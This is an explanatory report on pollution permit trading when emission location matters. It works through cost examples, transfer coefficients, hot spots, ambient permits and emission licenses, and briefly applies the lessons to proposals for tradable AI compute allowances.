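# Pollution Permits When Location Matters, and What the Results Mean for Trading AI Compute

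## Pollution permits and how pollutants spread

A pollution permit, or allowance, is a tradable right to release a fixed amount of a pollutant, usually one ton. The government caps total pollution, issues permits up to the cap and lets firms trade them. This arrangement, called cap-and-trade, has covered sulfur dioxide from American power stations and carbon dioxide from European industry. Economists like it because it limits pollution to a given total more cheaply than a rule that treats every plant alike. But trading a permit also moves pollution from the seller's neighborhood to the buyer's. This doesn't matter for some pollutants, but for others it can leave people downwind of the buyer with worse air than they would have had without the trade. Several writers have recently proposed similar permits for the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI), where a similar problem may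 arise.

### A cap, a permit and a price

The cap is the limit on the total pollution a group of sources may release over a period, normally a year. If the cap is 120 tons, the government issues 120 one-ton permits, and at the end of the year each firm must hold a permit for every ton it released. *Cap-and-Trade* (Tietenberg, 2010) describes how the American sulfur dioxide program enforces this rule. A year-end audit compares each utility's emissions with its permits, and a utility that holds too few pays a substantial penalty for each ton it is short and forfeits the same number of permits the following year.

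The government may auction the permits or give them away, often in proportion to past pollution. A firm that gets free permits still has a reason to pollute less, because it can sell any it does not use. Each ton it emits therefore costs it the price of a permit, just as it would if the firm had bought the permit. Trading sets the price. Firms that find pollution expensive to cut buy permits from firms that can cut it cheaply, and the price moves until firms want exactly as many permits as there are.

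### Two plants and 120 tons

Suppose that two plants, A and B, each emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year, and the government caps their total emissions at 120 tons, so together they must cut 80 tons. Each additional ton costs a plant more to cut than the last, since it might begin by burning cleaner fuel and end by installing expensive equipment. Let a cut of *a* tons cost plant A 5*a*² dollars and plant B 15*a*² dollars, so that the same cut costs B three times as much as A.

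The obvious rule is to make each plant cut 40 tons. Plant A then pays 5 × 40² = $8,000 and plant B pays 15 × 40² = $24,000, for a total of $32,000.

This is more than necessary because the plants' marginal costs, meaning the cost of cutting one more ton, are different. After a cut of *a* tons, the marginal cost is about 10*a* dollars for plant A and 30*a* dollars for plant B. At 40 tons each, A could cut one more ton for about 400 dollars, and B could save about 1,200 dollars by cutting one ton less. This swap would keep total emissions at 120 tons and lower the combined cost by about 800 dollars. Further swaps keep saving money, though a little less each time, until A cuts 60 tons and B cuts 20. At that point the marginal cost is 600 dollars at both plants, and another swap would cost A more than it saved B.

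The algebra gives the same answer. If A cuts *a* tons, B must cut 80 − *a*, and the total cost is

5*a*² + 15(80 − *a*)² = 24,000 + 20(*a* − 60)².

The last term is zero at *a* = 60 and positive everywhere else, so the lowest possible cost is 24,000 dollars. Equal cuts put A 20 tons away from 60, which adds 20 × 20² = 8,000 dollars. More generally, as long as each plant's marginal cost rises with its cuts, any plan that leaves two plants with different marginal costs is more expensive than necessary, because moving a ton of cuts from the plant with the higher marginal cost to the other would save money.

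A regulator who knew both cost formulas could order cuts of 60 and 20 tons, but regulators seldom know them, and firms have good reason to exaggerate their costs. Trading produces the same cuts without that information. Suppose each plant receives 60 permits. Each will cut emissions as long as cutting another ton costs less than a permit. At 300 dollars, A cuts 30 tons and B cuts 10. Together they would emit 160 tons, 40 more than the permits allow, so they bid the price up. At 900 dollars, they cut 90 and 30 tons, leaving 40 permits unused, so the price falls. It settles at 600 dollars, where A cuts 60 tons and B cuts 20.

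| | Equal cuts | After trading |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A cuts / emits | 40 / 60 tons | 60 / 40 tons |
| Plant B cuts / emits | 40 / 60 tons | 20 / 80 tons |
| Marginal cost at A / at B | $400 / $1,200 | $600 / $600 |
| Cost of A's cuts | $8,000 | $18,000 |
| Cost of B's cuts | $24,000 | $6,000 |
| Total cost of cuts | $32,000 | $24,000 |
| Payment for 20 permits | none | B pays A $12,000 |

Both plants are better off than under equal cuts. Plant A spends 18,000 dollars on cuts and collects 12,000 from B, which leaves it 2,000 dollars better off, and B is 6,000 better off. The initial allocation of permits doesn't affect the cuts. If the government had given all 120 permits to plant B, B would have sold 40 of them to A, and the plants would still have cut 60 and 20 tons, but A would have paid B.

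Two real plants would probably bargain over the price instead of accepting a going one, so A and B are best read as representing the many firms on each side of a market. The example also leaves out the time and effort that real trades take.

### Tons released and air breathed

So far this report has covered only emissions, the amounts of gas or particles that sources put into the air, measured here in tons per year. The pollution people breathe is measured as a concentration, the amount of a substance in the air at a particular place. Gas concentrations are usually given in parts per million or parts per billion. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Overview of Greenhouse Gases* compares one part per million to a drop of water in about 13 gallons.

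A cut in emissions may not bring an equal cut in the concentration on a given street, because concentrations also depend on wind and weather, hills, chemical reactions in the air and pollution that blows in from abroad. *Many factors contribute to air pollution concentration levels* (European Environment Agency, 2013) describes these influences. How much they matter varies greatly by pollutant.

Carbon dioxide is the easy case for pollution permits. It stays in the atmosphere long enough for winds to spread it around the globe, and according to the EPA, its measured level is roughly the same everywhere, regardless of the source. A ton released in Ohio therefore warms the planet as much as a ton released in Osaka. Economists call such a pollutant uniformly mixed, meaning that its harm depends only on the total released.

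Sulfur dioxide, by contrast, does not stay in the air long enough to even out across the globe. It comes mainly from power plants and other industrial facilities that burn fossil fuels. According to EPA's *Sulfur Dioxide Basics*, it makes breathing difficult, especially for children with asthma, and contributes to fine particles and acid rain. According to EPA's *Overview of Sulfur Dioxide (SO2) Air Quality in the United States* (2025), reactions with the hydroxyl radical alone would give it a lifetime of 7.2 days, and cloud droplets, rain and wet surfaces remove a good deal more. It is therefore a non-uniformly mixed pollutant, meaning that its harm per ton depends on where, how high or when a source releases it.

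Monitoring data show that sulfur dioxide levels are higher near large sources. For 2022 to 2024, EPA compared 141 monitors near such sources with 183 monitors in cities but away from them. The highest hourly reading of the day averaged 5.0 parts per billion near the sources and 1.3 at the other urban sites. Most of this gap comes from the bad days. The median daily peaks were similar, at 1.0 and 0.7, but the highest one percent were at least 62.7 parts per billion near the sources and at least 12.0 at the other sites. Local air can also be bad even when national emissions fall sharply. American emissions of sulfur dioxide fell by 89 percent between 2002 and 2024, yet a monitor near an industrial park in Missouri recorded 396 parts per billion on the measure that the health standard limits to 75.

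Tietenberg (1995), in *Tradeable Permits for Pollution Control when Emission Location Matters*, adds the height of the smokestack and the timing of the release to distance from the source as factors in where pollution ends up. A tall stack sends the gas farther away, so two plants side by side can have very different effects on the same town if their stacks differ in height. Weather can cancel the effect of height. The American Lung Association's *What Is Sulfur Dioxide?* describes some plumes that travel long distances before they reach the ground and others that a layer of warm air traps close to it.

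Suppose plant A is in empty country and plant B is just upwind of a town. If the pollutant is carbon dioxide, the trade harms nobody, since the total is 120 tons either way. If it is sulfur dioxide, the town is downwind of 80 tons instead of the 60 it would have faced under equal cuts, a third more. That is still less than the 100 tons B emitted before the cap, but if the town's air was bad enough to begin with, the trade may have kept it a hot spot, a place where pollution is unacceptably high. If B had been the plant with the cheaper cuts, trading would have made the town's air cleaner than equal cuts would have.

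Cuts of 60 and 20 tons, which equalize marginal costs, are still the cheapest way to bring total sulfur dioxide emissions down to 120 tons. They may not be the cheapest way to make the town's air safe, because a ton cut at B does more for the town than a ton cut at A. Tietenberg limits the standard proof that a single price minimizes cost to cases where every source's emissions have the same effect on the environmental target, or where the target is a limit on total emissions.

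### From Dales to the programs of the 1990s

Economists long favored a different remedy that A. C. Pigou had proposed in 1920, a tax on each ton of pollution equal to the damage done by the last ton. Lawmakers preferred command-and-control rules, which set a limit or require a technology for each source. By the 1960s both approaches had problems, since the rules ignored differences in cleanup costs between sources and nobody could measure the damage that the tax was supposed to equal.

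John Dales, an economist at the University of Toronto who worked on the pollution of the Great Lakes, offered a way around both. In *Pollution, Property and Prices*, Dales (1968) proposed "markets in pollution rights". Government would choose the total politically, and trade among polluters would determine how much each one cut. *Efficiency Without Optimality* (Berta 2020), a history of these proposals, stresses how modest this was. Dales thought economists could be of little help in choosing the total and confined their advice to how to reach it. Likewise, the two-plant example gives no reason to think that 120 tons is the right cap.

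Thomas Crocker had written about a market for air pollution two years earlier, and economists often credit him and Dales together. Berta thinks this is a mistake, because Crocker did not separate the choice of the standard from the trading that meets it, and Dales does not mention Crocker's work. William Baumol and Wallace Oates proved in 1971 that a uniform tax reaches a chosen total at least cost, and David Montgomery proved the same for permits in 1972. In the example, a tax of 600 dollars a ton would produce the same cuts as the permit market, but the government would have to find that rate by trial and error. Oates thought the economics of Dales's book was sound but "simply shook [his] head" at its political prospects.

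Pollution permits caught on because they solved political problems. In 1976 many American regions were about to miss their legal deadlines for clean air, and the EPA might have had to bar new factories there. Instead, it let them in if they bought reductions from existing plants equal to 120 percent of the pollution they would add, so each new factory lowered the region's total. But officials approved most trades one by one, and Tietenberg blames the cost of that process for the program's limited effect. The breakthrough came in 1990, when Congress passed a law on acid rain after two decades of failed bills. Permits had lowered the expected cost enough to get it through. The law aimed to cut annual sulfur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level by 2010. RECLAIM, a regional market for the Los Angeles area, followed in the same decade. The sulfur program let utilities trade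 ton for ton across the whole country, even though sulfur dioxide does not mix uniformly in the air. According to Tietenberg, models run beforehand had predicted that the cuts would fall in the right places anyway, so a more complicated system did not seem worth the trouble.

### Permits for computing power

Recent proposals would apply permit trading to AI. Compute is the computation used to build or run AI models, measured in hours of chip time or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A training run is one continuous use of compute to produce or improve a model, and answering users' questions afterwards takes more compute. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would keep one H100 busy at full speed for more than 3,000 years,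 so developers spread the work over thousands of chips. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, and Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, propose that governments cap compute and let companies trade the allowances. Bornstein and Bedi mainly want to save energy and help smaller firms, while Christoph wants to restrain the riskiest training runs. Much of the appeal of capping compute is that it is easy to measure, but Christoph also grants that "Compute is not harm". A meter counts an operation the same way whether it helps to answer a question about a recipe or to train a model with dangerous new abilities. As with sulfur dioxide and the town downwind of plant B, the question is whether a unit of compute is equally risky wherever a company uses it.

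## Testing whether permits can trade one for one

To find out whether a ton of pollution does the same harm wherever a firm releases it, a regulator has to link every source to every place where the pollutant's concentration matters. Montgomery (1972) worked out a way to do this in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, and Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg (1983) restated it in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*. The regulator first picks these places, called receptors. A receptor does not need a monitor. Krupnick and colleagues would pick spots with high concentrations from a map that combines monitor readings with a computer model of how pollution spreads.

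A transfer coefficient, written *d*ᵢⱼ, is the rise in concentration at receptor *j* from one more ton at source *i*. If source *i* emits *e*ᵢ tons, the concentration at receptor *j* is

*q*ⱼ = *d*₁ⱼ*e*₁ + *d*₂ⱼ*e*₂ + *d*₃ⱼ*e*₃ + …

with one term for each source. The formula assumes that the sources' effects simply add up and that a source's hundredth ton adds as much as its first. That is reasonable for a gas that only drifts and thins out, and less so for one that reacts with other pollutants on the way.

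Now suppose one source sells *t* permits to another. The seller emits *t* tons less and the buyer *t* tons more, so the concentration at receptor *j* changes by

(buyer's coefficient at *j* − seller's coefficient at *j*) × *t*.

This is zero only if the two coefficients are equal. So one-for-one trades between any two sources leave every concentration unchanged only if all sources have the same coefficient at each receptor. That coefficient can differ between receptors. A town in a hollow can collect more of the pollutant than a hilltop, as long as a ton adds the same amount to the town's air whichever source emits it, and likewise for the hilltop. When the condition holds, each concentration depends only on total emissions, so the cap alone controls it.

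### The town downwind of plant B

The two plants from the earlier example, with their cap of 120 tons, fail this test. Trading takes them from 60 tons each to 40 at plant A and 80 at plant B, which is just upwind of the town. Suppose each ton A emits in a year raises the town's average concentration by 0.2 parts per billion, and each ton from B raises it by 1.0. With equal cuts, the town's concentration is 0.2 × 60 + 1.0 × 60 = 72 parts per billion. After the trade it is 0.2 × 40 + 1.0 × 80 = 88, which is 22 percent higher, although total emissions have not changed.

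If the town's air-quality standard is 80, equal cuts meet it but the trade violates it. Tietenberg reports that in his 1982 simulation study with Scott Atkinson, trades in emission permits also violated standards that the existing rules were certain to meet.

Whether the town's concentration rises or falls depends on which plant buys permits. If B could have cut emissions more cheaply than A, A would have bought the 20 permits and the concentration would have fallen to 56. A regulator who does not know the firms' costs cannot predict which plant will buy, but can still work out the worst case. Plant B emitted 100 tons when pollution was free, so it would presumably never want more than 100 permits. If B held 100 and A held the other 20, the town's concentration would be 104. One-for-one trading would therefore keep the town within a standard of 110, even though the two coefficients differ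 by a factor of five.

### Equal harm from every ton

Concentrations matter because they cause harm, and a trade can change concentrations without changing the total harm. Suppose there is also a village beside plant A, where the coefficients are reversed, at 1.0 for A and 0.2 for B.

| | Equal cuts | After trading |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A / plant B emits | 60 / 60 tons | 40 / 80 tons |
| Concentration in the town | 72 | 88 |
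| Concentration in the village | 72 | 56 |
| Sum of the two | 144 | 144 |

If the town and the village have the same number of people, and harm rises in proportion to concentration, the trade adds as much harm in the town as it removes in the village. One more ton from a source causes harm at each receptor equal to the source's coefficient there times the harm from one more unit of concentration. One-for-one trading leaves total harm unchanged if the sum of these harms over all receptors is the same for every source. The sum is the same here because a ton from either plant adds 1.2 parts per billion across the two places. For a single receptor, *Regulation Across Space*, a set of lecture notes that follows a textbook by Charles Kolstad, gives the harm from one more ton as the source's coefficient times the harm per unit of concentration. In that case, a ton from each source causes equal harm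 only if the sources' coefficients are equal.

The harm version is easier to pass but harder to apply. According to Tietenberg, it requires data on emissions, transport, chemical reactions, people's exposure and the damage, and then a price for that damage, with gaps and uncertainties at every step. It is also morally contentious. If the town had 50,000 people and the village 500, a ton beside the village would count for very little, and the cheapest way to reduce harm would be to send pollution there. Tietenberg points out that this conflicts with the popular view that people should face equal risks wherever they live or work. Regulators who share that view should use the concentration version.

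If a law limits only total emissions, permits can always trade one for one, because every ton counts the same toward the limit. This kind of limit is the easiest to write rules for, but it doesn't control where the pollution goes.

### Stacks, seasons and other pollutants

Distance and wind explain why A and B differ. Krupnick and colleagues add the height and diameter of the stack and the temperature and exit speed of the gas. A tall stack usually has a low coefficient in the next town and a higher one a long way off, so the result of the test depends on which receptors the regulator includes. In a 1983 study of sulfur dioxide around Cleveland, which Tietenberg summarizes, Atkinson first counted only local receptors and then added limits on long-range transport. The added limits required relatively larger cuts from the sources with tall stacks. They also made location matter less overall.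 One-for-one permits cost 91 percent more than the cheapest way of meeting the standards with local receptors alone, and 40 percent more with the long-range limits.

Coefficients can also change after trading starts. Krupnick and colleagues warn that scrubbers, filters and other control equipment can alter how a plant's exhaust disperses. A scrubber that cools the gas, for example, tends to lower the plume. If a plant installs one and sells the permits it frees up, it emits fewer tons, but each remaining ton may pollute the nearby air more, so that air may improve proportionally less than the plant's emissions fall.

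Timing can cause trouble even when no permits are sold. If B spreads its 80 tons evenly over the year, the town's concentration is 88 in every season. If B emits 40 of them in the winter quarter, the winter concentration rises to 168, while the annual average stays at 88 and B still holds the right number of permits. Calm winter air could make this worse by raising B's coefficient in those months. Strictly speaking, any short-lived pollutant with a daily or hourly standard fails the test, because a ton released in January adds nothing to the air in July. Economists have proposed permits that are valid only at certain times, but an ordinary annual permit covers a ton emitted on any day, windy or calm.

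A pollutant can also pass the test when another pollutant from the same chimney fails it. Suppose A burns natural gas, B burns coal, and B buys carbon dioxide permits from A. The trade doesn't change the effect on the climate, but B burns more coal and so releases more sulfur dioxide and soot upwind of the town. To cover such co-pollutants, the regulator has to multiply each source's coefficient by the amount of the co-pollutant it releases per permit, then compare the products across sources. How often carbon trading has worsened local air in practice is an empirical question.

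### When spreading pollution evenly does more harm

So far harm has been proportional to concentration. If it rises with the square of concentration instead, each extra unit does more harm than the last. Equal cuts then leave the town and village with 72² + 72² = 10,368 units of harm in total, and the trade raises this to 88² + 56² = 10,880. This is the usual argument for spreading pollution out. But if each extra unit does less harm than the last, the trade lowers total harm, because the village gains more than the town loses. How harm rises with concentration is uncertain for some important pollutants. Goodkind, Coggins and Marshall, in *A Spatial Model of Air Pollution*, examined policies on fine particles under two different curves for the health effects, both from the same earlier research.

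Spreading pollution out can even be the worst choice. Baumol and Bradford (1972) showed in *Detrimental externalities and non-convexity of the production set* that when one industry's pollution damages another, the set of things an economy can produce may be non-convex, meaning that two combinations of output can both be possible while some mixture of them is not.

A simplified version of the model in *Trade, spatial separation, and the environment* (Copeland and Taylor, 1999) illustrates this. Two identical valleys have ten workers each, who either work in factories or farm. A factory worker makes one unit of goods. A farm worker grows 10 units of food, less one unit for every factory worker in the same valley, because smoke damages the crops. A valley with *M* factory workers therefore grows (10 − *M*)² units of food. It can produce 100 units of food and no goods, or 10 units of goods and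 no food. If it makes 5 units of goods, it grows only 25 units of food. If its production set were convex, it could grow 50.

Suppose the country wants 10 units of goods. With five factory workers in each valley, it grows 25 + 25 = 50 units of food. With all ten in one valley, that valley grows nothing and the other grows 100. Concentrating the smoke doubles the harvest without reducing the output of goods, although it may leave people in the smoky valley worse off.

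The even split is the worst arrangement, but comparing the damage from one more unit of pollution at each source would not reveal this. At the even split, one more factory worker in either valley reduces the harvest by 9 units of food, while one fewer raises it by 11. Moving a factory worker from one valley to the other therefore raises the total harvest by 2, and each further move raises it by more. A tax equal to the damage from one more unit of pollution would be the same in both valleys, so nobody would have a reason to leave the even split. *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set* (Baumol and Oates, 1988) concludes more generally that strong enough pollution can create several separate local optima, and that prices may steer society away from the best one.

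Copeland and Taylor credit Helfand and Rubin's *Spreading versus Concentrating Damages* (1994) with the policy lesson that governments should in many cases encourage damage to concentrate. They also cite Paul Burrows, who argued in 1986 that the problem has little practical importance for pollution policy. Whether concentrating damage is better depends largely on how quickly it builds up on each victim. Saak's *Spatial Arrangements of Externality Generating and Receiving Activities* (2003) studied neighboring farms where one crop harms another, for example through drifting pesticide. Grouping the harmful farms together leaves fewer victims along the border, but each of those victims has more harmful neighbors. If damage accumulates quickly on a single farm, spreading the harmful crop out can be better. A permit trade that makes one place dirtier and another cleaner is therefore not necessarily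 bad, and a regulator needs the actual damage curve to tell. This argument concerns only total damage, so a trade that lowers the total could still harm a town whose air is already unsafe.

### Pollutants that pass, or nearly pass

Carbon dioxide permits can trade one for one as far as climate damage is concerned, because winds spread the gas around the globe. The chemicals that damage the ozone layer also have global effects. Nives Dolšak reports in a chapter of Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012) that world consumption of the main group, the chlorofluorocarbons, fell from 1.1 million tons in 1986 to 35,000 in 2006 under an international agreement that made some use of tradable permits.

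Lead in gasoline is a more surprising case, because lead is poisonous and people breathe it near the road. American refiners began adding it in the 1920s to make engines run better, and by the early 1980s there was strong evidence that it harmed children's brains and raised adults' blood pressure. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) describes how the EPA removed most of it. From 1982 the agency limited refiners to an average of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline, and it cut the limit to 0.5 grams in 1985 and 0.1 in 1986. Until the end of 1987 refiners could trade to meet the limit. A refiner that made 10 million gallons under the first limit could use 11 million grams of lead, and if it used only 8 million, it could sell a competitor the right to use the other 3 million. Trades covered about 7 percent of the lead refiners used in mid-1983 and over half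 by mid-1987.

Those trades could easily have produced hot spots if refineries had released the lead, but cars released it, often far from the refinery. According to Tietenberg, the pipelines also mixed gasoline from different refiners. A busy street had far more lead in its air than a country road, but a gram of lead from any refiner added roughly the same amount to that street's air. The test only requires the coefficients at each receptor to be about the same for every source, and they were, even though they differed between receptors.

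Small refiners tended to buy lead rights from large ones, and Newell and Rogers grant that a region supplied mainly by small refineries might have received fuel with more lead. They doubt that a uniform standard would have protected such a region, since the EPA's 1979 rules had allowed the smallest refiners 2.65 grams of lead per gallon while large ones had to average 0.8. That is a fair point about how regulators had behaved, but it does not show that the fuel was evenly mixed everywhere.

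Some pollutants that do not mix evenly can still come close to trading one for one. In Santiago, Chile, the government used one-for-one permits for soot and similar particles. Tietenberg explains that the required cuts were so large that officials could expect any shifts in emissions from trading to be small by comparison. Simulations give a rough measure of how poorly one-for-one trading suits a pollutant. Tietenberg collected studies that compared the cost of meeting air-quality standards with one-for-one permits to the lowest possible cost. For sulfates in Los Angeles, the permits cost only 7 percent more. For nitrogen dioxide in Chicago, they cost 34 times as much, because when permits ignore location, emissions have to fall everywhere to clean up the worst spot.

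### A checklist for regulators

The questions below are in the order a regulator would need the answers. The transfer coefficients are the hardest to estimate. They require a model of how the air carries pollution, but the regulator doesn't need to know what it costs each firm to cut emissions. The last question matters only if the pollutant fails an earlier one.

| Question | Data the regulator needs | One-for-one trading is safe if |
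|---|---|---|
| Is the goal to limit total tons, concentrations or harm? | The purpose of the law | Only total tons matter |
| Where could the air become unacceptable? | Monitor readings, a model of how the pollutant spreads, a map of where people live | There are no such places |
| Does a ton from every source add the same amount at each of those places? | Each source's location, stack height and diameter, gas temperature and exit speed; weather records | The coefficients at each place are about equal |
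| Does it matter when a source emits? | Emissions and weather by season and hour; the period over which the standard takes its average | The pollutant lasts much longer than that period |
| Will new control equipment change the coefficients? | Engineers' estimates of the exhaust after installation | The changes are small |
| What else comes out with the capped pollutant? | Each source's emissions of other pollutants per permit; existing limits on them | Other rules keep those pollutants at safe levels |
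| Does harm rise in proportion to concentration? | Health studies that cover the range of concentrations trading could produce; the number of people exposed | The curve is close to a straight line over that range |
| How bad could the worst trade be? | The number of permits; what each source would emit without a cap | Every place meets its standard even if the sources with the highest coefficients hold all the permits they could use |

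## Permits tied to air quality at each place

One-for-one permits cap tons, while the town's standard caps a concentration, so they can leave the town downwind of plant B with worse air. Ambient permits cap the concentration itself. Each permit lets its holder add one unit, say one part per billion, to the concentration at one receptor. For each receptor, the regulator issues as many permits as the limit there allows. Montgomery, who called them pollution licenses, proved that trading them meets every limit at the lowest total cost to the polluters.

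### The cheapest way to meet every limit

Let *C*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ) be what source *i* spends on control when it emits *e*ᵢ tons, and let *MC*ᵢ be its marginal cost. Let *L*ⱼ be the limit at receptor *j*. The limits can differ from place to place, and Krupnick and colleagues suggest that a regulator might set stricter ones where many people live. The task is to make the total cost

*C*₁(*e*₁) + *C*₂(*e*₂) + *C*₃(*e*₃) + …

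as small as possible while every receptor *j* meets its limit:

*d*₁ⱼ*e*₁ + *d*₂ⱼ*e*₂ + *d*₃ⱼ*e*₃ + … ≤ *L*ⱼ.

Let *p*ⱼ be the amount by which the cost of the cheapest plan would fall if the limit at receptor *j* were one unit looser. Where that plan already keeps the air cleaner than the limit, a looser limit saves nothing, so *p*ⱼ is zero.

Now let source *i* emit one ton more than the plan allows. It saves *MC*ᵢ. But the concentration at each receptor *j* rises by *d*ᵢⱼ, and the other sources have to undo that rise, at a cost of *p*ⱼ per unit. The extra ton therefore costs them *p*₁*d*ᵢ₁ + *p*₂*d*ᵢ₂ + … in all. If source *i* saved more than this, the plan would not be the cheapest, because the extra ton would lower the total cost. If it saved less, the source should cut one ton more. So at the cheapest plan

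*MC*ᵢ = *p*₁*d*ᵢ₁ + *p*₂*d*ᵢ₂ + *p*₃*d*ᵢ₃ + …

for every source that cuts some of its emissions but not all of them. Atkinson (1983), in *Marketable Pollution Permits and Acid Rain Externalities*, derives the same equation by calculus, following Montgomery. With one-for-one permits, every source ends up with the same marginal cost. Here a source that does a lot of damage at a receptor near its limit should go on cutting long after a distant source has stopped.

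### Why trade leads to the same plan

Suppose the regulator gives firm *i* a starting stock of *s*ᵢⱼ permits for receptor *j*, and that these permits trade at a price *p*ⱼ. A firm that emits *e*ᵢ tons needs *d*ᵢⱼ*e*ᵢ of them. It buys what it lacks or sells what it has left over, so its total cost is

*C*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ) + *p*₁(*d*ᵢ₁*e*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ₁) + *p*₂(*d*ᵢ₂*e*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ₂) + …

Cutting one more ton costs the firm *MC*ᵢ and saves it *p*₁*d*ᵢ₁ + *p*₂*d*ᵢ₂ + … in permits. The firm cuts until the two are equal, which is the equation for the cheapest plan. Prices settle when, for each receptor, either firms want exactly as many permits as the regulator issued, or the price is zero and some permits are left over. This matches the rule that *p*ⱼ is zero wherever the air is cleaner than its limit. The market and the cheapest plan therefore satisfy the same conditions, and if costs behave as described below,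 only a cheapest plan can satisfy them.

The starting stocks *s*ᵢⱼ make a firm richer or poorer, but they don't depend on how much it emits, so they don't affect how much it cuts. Tietenberg (2003) calls this "a rather remarkable corollary". Final emissions are the same whether a regulator gives the permits to old plants, auctions them or uses them to win over opponents. The regulator needs to know only the limits and the transfer coefficients, not what any firm pays to cut pollution.

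### A limit of 72 for the town

At 100 tons each, with coefficients of 0.2 for plant A and 1.0 for plant B, the plants put the town's concentration at 120. If the limit is 72, the cuts must take off 48. When A cuts *a* tons and B cuts *b* tons, this means

0.2*a* + *b* = 48.

The marginal costs are 10*a* for A and 30*b* for B. With one receptor and a permit price *p*, the cheapest plan satisfies 10*a* = 0.2*p* and 30*b* = *p*, so *a* = *p*/50 and *b* = *p*/30. Substituting these into the first equation gives a price of about 1,286 dollars per part per billion. At that price, A cuts 25.7 tons and B cuts 42.9.

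| | Equal cuts | One-for-one permits | Ambient permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits issued | none | 80, for one ton each | 72, for one part per billion each |
| A cuts / B cuts | 40 / 40 tons | 90 / 30 tons | 25.7 / 42.9 tons |
| Total emissions | 120 tons | 80 tons | 131.4 tons |
| Concentration in the town | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Cost of the last ton at A / at B | $400 / $1,200 | $900 / $900 | $257 / $1,286 |
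| Cost of the last part per billion at A / at B | $2,000 / $1,200 | $4,500 / $900 | $1,286 / $1,286 |
| Total cost of cuts | $32,000 | $54,000 | $30,857 |

All three policies give the town the same air quality. One-for-one permits are by far the most expensive because they equalize the cost per ton, even though a ton cut at B improves the town's air five times as much as a ton cut at A. Under these permits, the last improvement in the town's air costs five times as much at A as at B. Ambient permits equalize the cost of improving the town's air, and they leave total emissions higher than either of the other policies does.

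The final cuts don't depend on how the regulator first divides the permits. Suppose it gives each plant the ambient permits it would need after equal cuts, 12 for A and 60 for B. A then buys about 2.9 permits from B for 3,673 dollars, whereas in the one-for-one market B was the buyer. Compared with equal cuts, B cuts 2.9 tons more and A emits 14.3 tons more. Both gain, A by about 1,020 dollars and B by about 122. If the regulator gave all 72 permits to A instead, B would have to pay A more than 73,000 dollars for the 57 it needs, but A would still cut 25.7 tons and B 42.9.

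The 54,000 dollar figure is favorable to one-for-one permits because it assumes the regulator knows that 80 tons is the right cap, which takes both plants' cost formulas to work out. Without the formulas, a cautious regulator would cap emissions at 72 tons in case B ended up with every permit, and the cuts would cost 61,440 dollars. Many American states instead used a rule of thumb called rollback, which assumes that cutting emissions by a given percentage lowers the worst concentration by the same percentage. Rollback would set the town's cap at 120 tons, and trading would raise the concentration to 88. *The Empirical Properties of Two Classes of Designs for Transferable Discharge Permit Markets* (Atkinson and Tietenberg, 1982) tested this rule in a simulation of the 27 largest sources of soot and similar particles around St. Louis. When the regulator aimed for 2 micrograms per cubic meter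 from those sources, trade in emission permits produced 4.4 at the worst receptor, while ambient permits meet the target by construction.

### A second receptor

Ambient permits protect only the places they cover. Suppose a hamlet without them lies near plant A, and each ton from A adds 0.8 parts per billion there, while each ton from B adds 0.1. If both plants make equal cuts, the hamlet's concentration is 54 parts per billion. Under the cheapest plan that meets the town's limit, it is about 65, because A emits more than it would with equal cuts.

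Let the regulator set a limit of 60 for the hamlet and issue 60 permits for it, alongside the 72 for the town. Each plant now needs two kinds of permit for the same ton, and both limits bind:

0.2*e*ₐ + 1.0*e*ᵦ = 72 and 0.8*e*ₐ + 0.1*e*ᵦ = 60.

The solution is that A emits 67.7 tons and B emits 58.5, so their marginal costs are about 323 and 1,246 dollars. The two prices must satisfy

0.2*p*₁ + 0.8*p*₂ = 323 and 1.0*p*₁ + 0.1*p*₂ = 1,246,

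which gives about 1,237 dollars for a town permit and 95 for a hamlet permit. A holds 13.5 town permits and 54.2 hamlet permits, and B holds 58.5 and 5.8. The cuts cost 31,101 dollars in total, only 243 more than when the hamlet had no limit.

The price of a town permit fell by 49 dollars when the hamlet got its limit, because A's extra cuts help the town too. This overlap can make prices erratic. In their St. Louis simulation, Atkinson and Tietenberg tightened the limits at all nine receptors together and found that the price at one of them fell from 2,606 dollars to zero as the limit went from 2 micrograms to 1. Another receptor had become so hard to clean up that the cuts needed there were enough to meet the limits at the others. At most three of the nine receptors had a price above zero at any one level of control. Prices like these would make it hard for firms to plan purchases of equipment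 that lasts for decades.

### What the proof assumes

Montgomery's result needs convex costs, meaning that each further ton costs at least as much to cut as the last. Equipment that comes in fixed sizes can violate this condition. Suppose plant B can either install a scrubber that removes 90 tons or do nothing. At a low permit price it does nothing and needs 100 town permits, and at a high price it installs the scrubber and needs 10. Plant A never needs more than 20. Together the plants need at least 100 permits at a low price and at most 30 at a high one, so there is no price at which they would buy exactly 72. In a region with hundreds of sources, a jump in one plant's demand would matter much less.

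The coefficients also have to stay fixed. When new control equipment changes them, the regulator has to recalculate how many permits the plant needs for each ton.

Finally, firms must take prices as given, which two plants bargaining with each other would not do. Atkinson simulated a market for the 25 largest sources of sulfur dioxide around Cleveland, which had only eight owners. This did not worry him, because laboratory markets with as few as four buyers and sellers had quickly settled at the competitive price. Those experiments are less reassuring for ambient permits than for a single regional market, because the only buyers and sellers at a given receptor are the firms whose emissions reach it.

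### Emission licenses and their two flaws

Montgomery also analyzed a design that spares firms from buying separate permits for each receptor. His emission licenses let a firm emit a set number of tons. Under a nondegradation condition, firms may trade the licenses only if the trade doesn't raise the concentration at any receptor, so air that was safe before trading stays safe. But the final cost depends on who gets the licenses at the start.

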